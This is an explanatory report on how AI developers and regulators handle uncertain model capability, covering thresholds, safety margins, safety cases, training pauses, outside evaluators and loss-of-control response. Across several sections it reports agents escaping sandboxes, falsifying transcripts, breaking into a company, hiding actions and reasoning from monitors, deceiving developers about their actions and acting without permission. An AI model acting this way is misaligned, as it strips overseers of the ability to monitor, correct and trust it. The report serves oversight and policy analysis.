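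OpenAI's 2025 framework left several capabilities that matter for control out of its tracked categories. OpenAI placed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, self-copying and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and it handled persuasion outside the framework. A model could therefore have become much better at evading its overseers without reaching any threshold.

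### Crossed, ruled out or neither

Suppose a company sets a threshold for time horizon. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. This would be good evidence that the model had passed a threshold of five hours and had not reached one of 100 hours. If the threshold were 40 hours, the company could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

A company that adds safeguards only after proof that a model has reached a danger level treats uncertain cases as safe. It could then put off expensive safeguards by testing badly, since a poor harness or too few tasks would leave the result in doubt. If the company must add safeguards unless it can rule out the danger, bad testing leads to more safeguards, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

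The drawback of this second rule is false alarms. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. Interrupting legitimate work unnecessarily is clearly the smaller mistake when a capability could contribute to mass deaths, but this is less obvious for milder dangers.

### Anthropic's decisions on weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. These made the model harder to steal or misuse for weapons. Anthropic used them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, though it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on whether someone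 could make something like COVID: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic based its decision on tests and modelling, and did not claim that any novice had succeeded.

The laboratory trial with novices that summer found no clear benefit from language models, but its results were too uncertain to show that Anthropic was wrong to act.

Anthropic also said it had ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning. The policy of May 2025 contained general ASL-4 thresholds but no such tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. Even so, a company that rules out a danger level is harder to trust if it has not said beforehand which results would count as a warning.

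Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, had reached one weapons threshold but not the next. Two such levels can be far apart. According to its June system card, Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A few successes on hard tasks can establish that a model has reached the lower level, but the claim that it has not reached the higher one depends on its failures, which are weaker evidence.

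### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

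OpenAI based its August statement on a few days of preliminary tests and the judgement of experts. Without waiting for more evidence, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classified the model as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full administrator control of a well-protected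 operating system.

These working attacks are strong evidence of capability, but they may not meet the threshold as OpenAI wrote it. The first route requires success against "many" critical systems, and the examples OpenAI described involve browser software and one operating system. Even so, it was safer to classify the model as Critical.

OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after the classification because it judged its safeguards sufficient. The main uncertainty became whether those safeguards would work. In tests of attempts to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. The case for release therefore depends heavily on the filters and monitoring behind the refusals, and on whether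 they miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

### How large a safety margin needs to be

A safety margin is the distance a company keeps between a model's measured capability and a threshold, to allow for error and growth. Suppose a company sets a threshold of 100 hours. Its best model has a measured time horizon of 16 hours, with an upper bound of 55, and time horizons double every four months. The time left before the company's models reach the threshold is:

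t = d × log₂(T / h)

Here d is the doubling time, T is the threshold and h is the current time horizon. t is about 10.6 months if h is 16 hours, and about 3.4 months if h is 55 hours.

Suppose the company tests every six months. By the next test, its models' time horizon would be about 45 hours if the first figure is right, and the company would still have time to prepare. If the second figure is right, the time horizon would be about 156 hours, and the models would have passed the threshold more than two and a half months earlier.

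The same formula gives the level at which the company should act. It has to allow for growth until the next test and for the time it needs to build safeguards. If m is the total in months, the company should act once the time horizon could be above:

T / 2^(m/d)

If tests are six months apart and safeguards take no time to build, this level is about 35 hours. If safeguards take three months to build, it falls to 21 hours. The measured value of 16 hours is below both levels, but its upper bound of 55 hours is above both. A company that relied on its best estimate would wait, while one that wanted to rule out the danger would start building safeguards now.

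Slower growth would not help much. If time horizons doubled only every seven months, a model at 55 hours would still reach the threshold in about six months, just as the next test was due. Better measurement could help more. If further tests lowered the upper bound from 55 hours to 20, the company would have at least nine months before the threshold was reached at the original growth rate.

### Margins and test intervals in company policies

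Early policies mostly set their test intervals by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. In its 2023 framework, which *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* discusses, OpenAI promised to test its models at every doubling of effective compute. In its policy of the same year, Anthropic promised tests at every fourfold increase and at least every three months, with a safety margin to cover a sixfold increase. Google DeepMind aimed in its 2024 framework to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

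Testing at intervals based on compute makes tests more frequent when development speeds up. But a better harness can make a model more capable without more training, so a company also needs tests at fixed times. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that covers both. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better harnesses and instructions, plus extra training with up to 10% of the original compute. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to assess its safety again.

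A one-year margin is demanding. If the company in the example above allowed for a year of growth at the four-month doubling rate, a model's measured time horizon would have to be below 12.5 hours to stay under the 100-hour threshold. Much of that growth comes from new models, though, so an allowance for only a better harness would probably be smaller.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. These reviews catch a dangerous model before more people gain access to it. They don't specify how far below a threshold the model must be, so they don't replace a safety margin.

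### From "it cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

Companies have begun to justify such decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. Buhl and colleagues explain that safety cases emerged after industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies examine their systems thoroughly. A safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so it fails if the evidence is inconclusive.

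A developer can argue that a weak system is unable to cause serious harm. The software company could make this argument as long as its agent kept failing to find a way around the permission limits, even with a good harness and several serious attempts. Once the agent could find one, the company would have to argue that other safeguards would stop the agent. If the company could not show that either, it would have to argue that the agent would not use the ability.

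The second argument needs evidence from people or systems that try hard to break the safeguards. Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as finding no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that take more effort, or escapes that the monitors would notice but might not stop in time.

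A case that depends on monitoring may also weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told Astra to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

The third argument is the hardest to support with current evidence. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". But a released model needs access to users' files and the internet to be useful, so its safety depends more on good behaviour. The argument that a model is safe can therefore change between training and release.

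Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety target in which a system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Clean test results alone cannot establish a figure that low. Even OpenAI's large replay of coding tasks could not rule out a rate of one harmful plan in every 18,000 tasks. A developer would need to base its argument on several independent safeguards, and it could easily overestimate how independent they are.

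Critics of safety cases in other industries warn that a bad one can give false assurance, because safety cases are hard to write well and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about using them for the most advanced AI as "nascent".

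### OpenAI's proposal for large training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

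Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the technical guidelines. Developers would track how often a model recognises tests and block further progress once the rate reaches a level they have set. They would store transcripts so that no person or AI agent could alter them later. They would also withhold a model's written reasoning from automatic graders, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished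 models inside or outside the company.

Several of these measures respond to failures in July, when agents falsified transcripts and staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to it. The automatic pause would not have helped in that case, since staff had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more relevant rule, which the company introduced in August. After an urgent alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the activity.

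By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The managers who hold the vetoes still work for a company that benefits from finishing the run, so the reviews are more convincing if outsiders can check them.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Companies also paused training several times in 2026 or postponed a release while they worked on safeguards.

| Decision | Main reason | Outcome |
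|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might be Critical | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run | New safety and security requirements | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training in September | Ended on 1 October, after 11 days |
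| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | No release; OpenAI hopes to train the base model further |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Higher safety and security standards | From November to January, and longer if necessary |
| Anthropic postpones the general release of some advanced models | The models did not meet its standards | No end date announced |

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended its September pause and resumed training at the start of the month with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified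 this.

The safeguards that OpenAI added use a lot of computing power. In August it estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A competitor that skipped this monitoring could use that computing power to make its models more capable.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, and no capability threshold was involved. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It also pressed on with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If he is right, the decision is only modest evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable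 model for safety, since users would have disliked this one anyway.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

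Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days in his suggested rules for such work. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed.

These delays are short compared with the error in measuring capability. If time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 27% during a six-week delay and about 6% during an 11-day pause. The uncertainty interval for Claude Mythos Preview corresponded to nearly eleven months of progress. A company can use six weeks to close known security holes, but it will probably still not know exactly how capable its models are.

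### Whether a company will stop alone

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the world still gets the dangerous models, and the more careful company loses its influence over how they develop. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

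Amodei made a broader case against stopping in his November essay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Obsolete asked of the 2025 changes what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny, and that objection applies with more force to this change. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and a company is least likely to have a comfortable lead when competition is most intense. Anthropic's November delay shows that it will still accept some cost voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called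 the delays "costly", and they came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and it had released new versions of its top models earlier that month.

OpenAI now argues for limits that all developers would share. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit not to pass certain capability levels until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports his concern that AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that monitoring could fail to keep up. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that the company often had to make safety decisions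 without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in five lowers it to 5. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into pieces of different sizes. According to TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledges this problem and also that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

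A shared limit based on perplexity would also need a safety margin, because a model could stay just above the agreed value while a better harness made it much more dangerous. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity. OpenAI has not said who would enforce the limits.

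## Who outside the companies can check, and with what powers?

Outsiders cannot verify most of what a developer says about its models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this an information asymmetry between companies and society. Developers largely design the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas independent bodies assess new medicines and aircraft.

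A developer can give a false impression just by choosing what to share. Suppose it has 1,000 transcripts of an agent's work, and the agent hides something in 20 of them. An outsider who picks 150 at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, but may see none if the developer picks the 150.

### What an outside checker needs

To judge whether a model is safe enough, and to make that judgement count, an outside body needs:

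- access to the model, its internal workings and the records of its training and use
- time to test it before release
- enough computing power to draw out its best performance
- skilled staff
- authority to act on what they find.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

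Raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its score, and AISI found that it also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows the value of skilled staff. Specialists at the US government's testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. They first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team that knew conventional security but not AI agents might have accepted the first conclusion and reported that the product was safe.

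### Government institutes and private evaluators

None of the main outside bodies has everything on the list.

| Need | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can demand it by law | Whatever each developer agrees to |
| Time before release | Tests some unreleased models | Tests some unreleased models | No power to approve models in advance | Varies by agreement |
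| Money and computing power | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Building its own test environments | Companies supply model use; METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Skilled staff | Publishes technical tests regularly | Departures and no permanent head | Gets technical help from METR | Six people inside Anthropic |
| Authority | Can report and advise | Can report and advise | Can fine companies and restrict or recall models | Can publish, subject to redactions |

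The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes its task as measuring the "demonstrable risks" of advanced AI, including help with chemical or biological weapons.

The centre is poorly equipped for that task. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's and that it has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Officials asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think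 the arrangement could bring it more prominence and money. The centre may still do good work in private, but people outside government can't check a company's claims against unpublished tests.

The centre may get more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill, H.R. 9363, that would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

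The EU has strong legal powers but less access. In May 2026, the European Commission still had no hands-on access to the most capable models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. It had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, which the UK institute had already tested without any legal power to demand access. An evaluator that developers trust can therefore learn more than a regulator that has strong powers but has not yet used them.

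Voluntary access can also produce findings that a company would rather not hear. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had agreed to both exercises, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

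### What EU law requires when capability is uncertain

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties do not depend on proof that the model is dangerous, so an inconclusive test does not remove them.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, asking about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92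 and request access to the source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to reduce a risk if that evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Establishing such a concern is easier than showing that a model has crossed a danger level, but the Commission still needs evidence, so its own testing matters. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

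So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report is of little use when a company does not know what its agents are doing.

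The Commission might open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Act exempts some research, which could protect companies whose models misbehaved in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk.

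### State laws and reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It does not set the thresholds or specify how certain a developer must be. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, including models the public never sees. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might therefore violate the law by hiding a worrying result, but not necessarily by honestly misjudging a model.

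Deadlines for reporting incidents vary.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

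These reporting deadlines start only once the developer knows something about the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after it began. If the incident qualified, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

The July incident might not have required reporting in California. SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue over both conditions. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is will also be unsure whether it has to report, so the law would work better if it required reporting doubtful cases too.

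The penalties also differ widely. The EU could fine a company with annual sales of $40 billion up to 3% of those sales, or $1.2 billion. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and New York's law sets a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations. California can also put pressure on companies by suing them, as it did with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that state attorneys general obtained safety commitments from OpenAI, and that OpenAI's non-profit must answer for how the company handled the July breach.

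Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, but only from 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold between audits. An annual audit can check whether a company keeps its promises and maintains proper records, but its findings about a particular model may be out of date within months.

In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify developers' safety measures. Developers that passed would get some legal protection. Private certifiers could bring in expertise the state lacks, but developers might choose the most lenient one. Another California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by them.

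### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so each company could hire a different auditor to apply a different standard.

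By early December, the accord had produced mainly deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

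In June, Trump ordered a separate, voluntary scheme under which the government could examine advanced models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The US centre has a role in this scheme, so its shortage of staff and money matters there too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping this promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings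 about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
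| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
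| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful. If Apollo finds that the safeguards would miss a model working against its developers, there would be much less reason to rely on OpenAI's monitoring. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall well short of the promise Sam Altman made in September. The engagements are short, evaluators can't use the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo may speak to.

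OpenAI says it needs to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls the current arrangement a first phase, with longer embedded work to follow. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least know where evidence was missing.

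Employees may be reluctant to speak freely to evaluators, even those they are allowed to meet. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, a dispute like this could discourage other employees from telling evaluators where to look.

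### Objections to stronger outside checks

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, because the training details that may explain why a model misbehaves may also be valuable to competitors. A government with a copy of a dangerous model would be a target for thieves. Outside testers can also lose control of a model, as AISI did in July. It has since tightened its security and says it has more work to do.

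The risk of leaks is a stronger reason to control outside evaluators' access carefully than to give them little access. Under METR's arrangement at Anthropic, evaluators work on company hardware and can't see the model's architecture, but they still see much more than they could from outside. The public right to challenge redactions also makes it harder for the company to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

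Thorough checking needs many people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He would still rather have the six than nobody. The cost of a larger team looks modest compared with what the industry spends. Anthropic and its partner Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each, which is at least 20 times the US centre's budget.

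Evaluators may also be lenient with companies that choose them, pay them or control their access. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, Accenture's AI business. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for risk assessments, but it still depends on the companies for access.

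A government could reduce this dependence by charging developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. The evaluators would then depend on the government, which may have its own reasons to want favourable results. The changes at the US centre show this risk. Several evaluators with different funders would be harder to influence than one, if they could all publish their findings.

Regulators without expertise could block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one because they misunderstood a test. The Panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector. But the UK institute shows that a government can build a capable team, and the EU AI Office already gets technical help from METR. A regulator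 can also make the developer prove its case, then hire specialists to look for weaknesses in it. That takes fewer staff than repeating every test, though someone at the regulator still has to recognise a weak argument.

### Who could stop a release

Of these bodies, only the European Commission has explicit legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market because of the risk it poses, and only within the EU. It had not used this power by early December. The UK institute, the US centre and private evaluators can warn a company or the public, but the company decides whether to go ahead. California and New York can fine a developer or take it to court for breaking their transparency laws, but those laws don't require state approval for a release.

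The US government can restrict a model in other ways. Financial Express reports that Anthropic faced temporary export restrictions from the Commerce Department in June, after a dispute over its models and the Pentagon. Export restrictions can take effect quickly, but they weren't designed for judging safety tests, and a government could use them against a company for unrelated reasons.

Powers over releases also come too late for some dangers. The July breach mostly involved an unreleased model, which nobody could have recalled. To prevent a similar attack, an outside body would need access to a model during training or internal testing, and the power to make the company stop. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI may see such a danger early, but they have no power to halt the work.

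## What would a response to loss of control require?

If nobody stops a dangerous system in time, people have to respond while it is acting. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for analysing or responding to such incidents. Other researchers have since published more detailed plans. These plans define loss of control differently, but in all of them most of the work happens before an incident. Once an incident begins, responders have to decide how much to shut down before they know what the system can do.

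### Warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for serious threats. They list seven behaviours that would point towards loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating users or operators
- deceiving people
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
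- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing the wrong goal, like the agent that ignored the coin
- drifting away from good behaviour over time.

They call these indicators, and they call a documented case of one an indication. The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
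| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections failing and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared, so the world is past level 0. The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents gained access nobody had given them, falsified records and broke into a real company, which looks more like level 4. A scale based on where the effects occur would classify such cases better than one based on where the system was running.

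The levels also track observed behaviour, which depends partly on capability. A weak agent that lies clumsily gets caught, while a stronger one may leave no evidence. If reports of deception fell after a company upgraded its agent, the agent might have become more honest or just better at deceiving people.

Somani and colleagues found that detecting loss of control relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments track computing resources better. Tracking might reveal a large, unexplained user of computing power even if nobody had noticed the agent's behaviour.

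### Deciding how serious an incident is

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher proposes a way to grade responses. Class 0 covers local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by disconnecting a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power and factories. He admits that the boundaries between the classes are unclear.

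He also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, trading agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, without resisting anyone. Gruetzemacher would use circuit-breakers for this, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls or shut down a nuclear reactor. In an adversarial case, a system works against the responders, who would escalate step by step, with more senior people authorising each step, and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

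Circuit-breakers avoid part of the problem of uncertain capability because people choose the trigger in advance, so nobody has to judge the system during the incident. For example, the software company could automatically suspend its agent whenever it tried to change its own permissions. But a capable agent might learn what the trigger is and avoid it, which is one reason not to rely on circuit-breakers alone against an adversary.

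In adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher judges the danger by how capable the system is and how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure.
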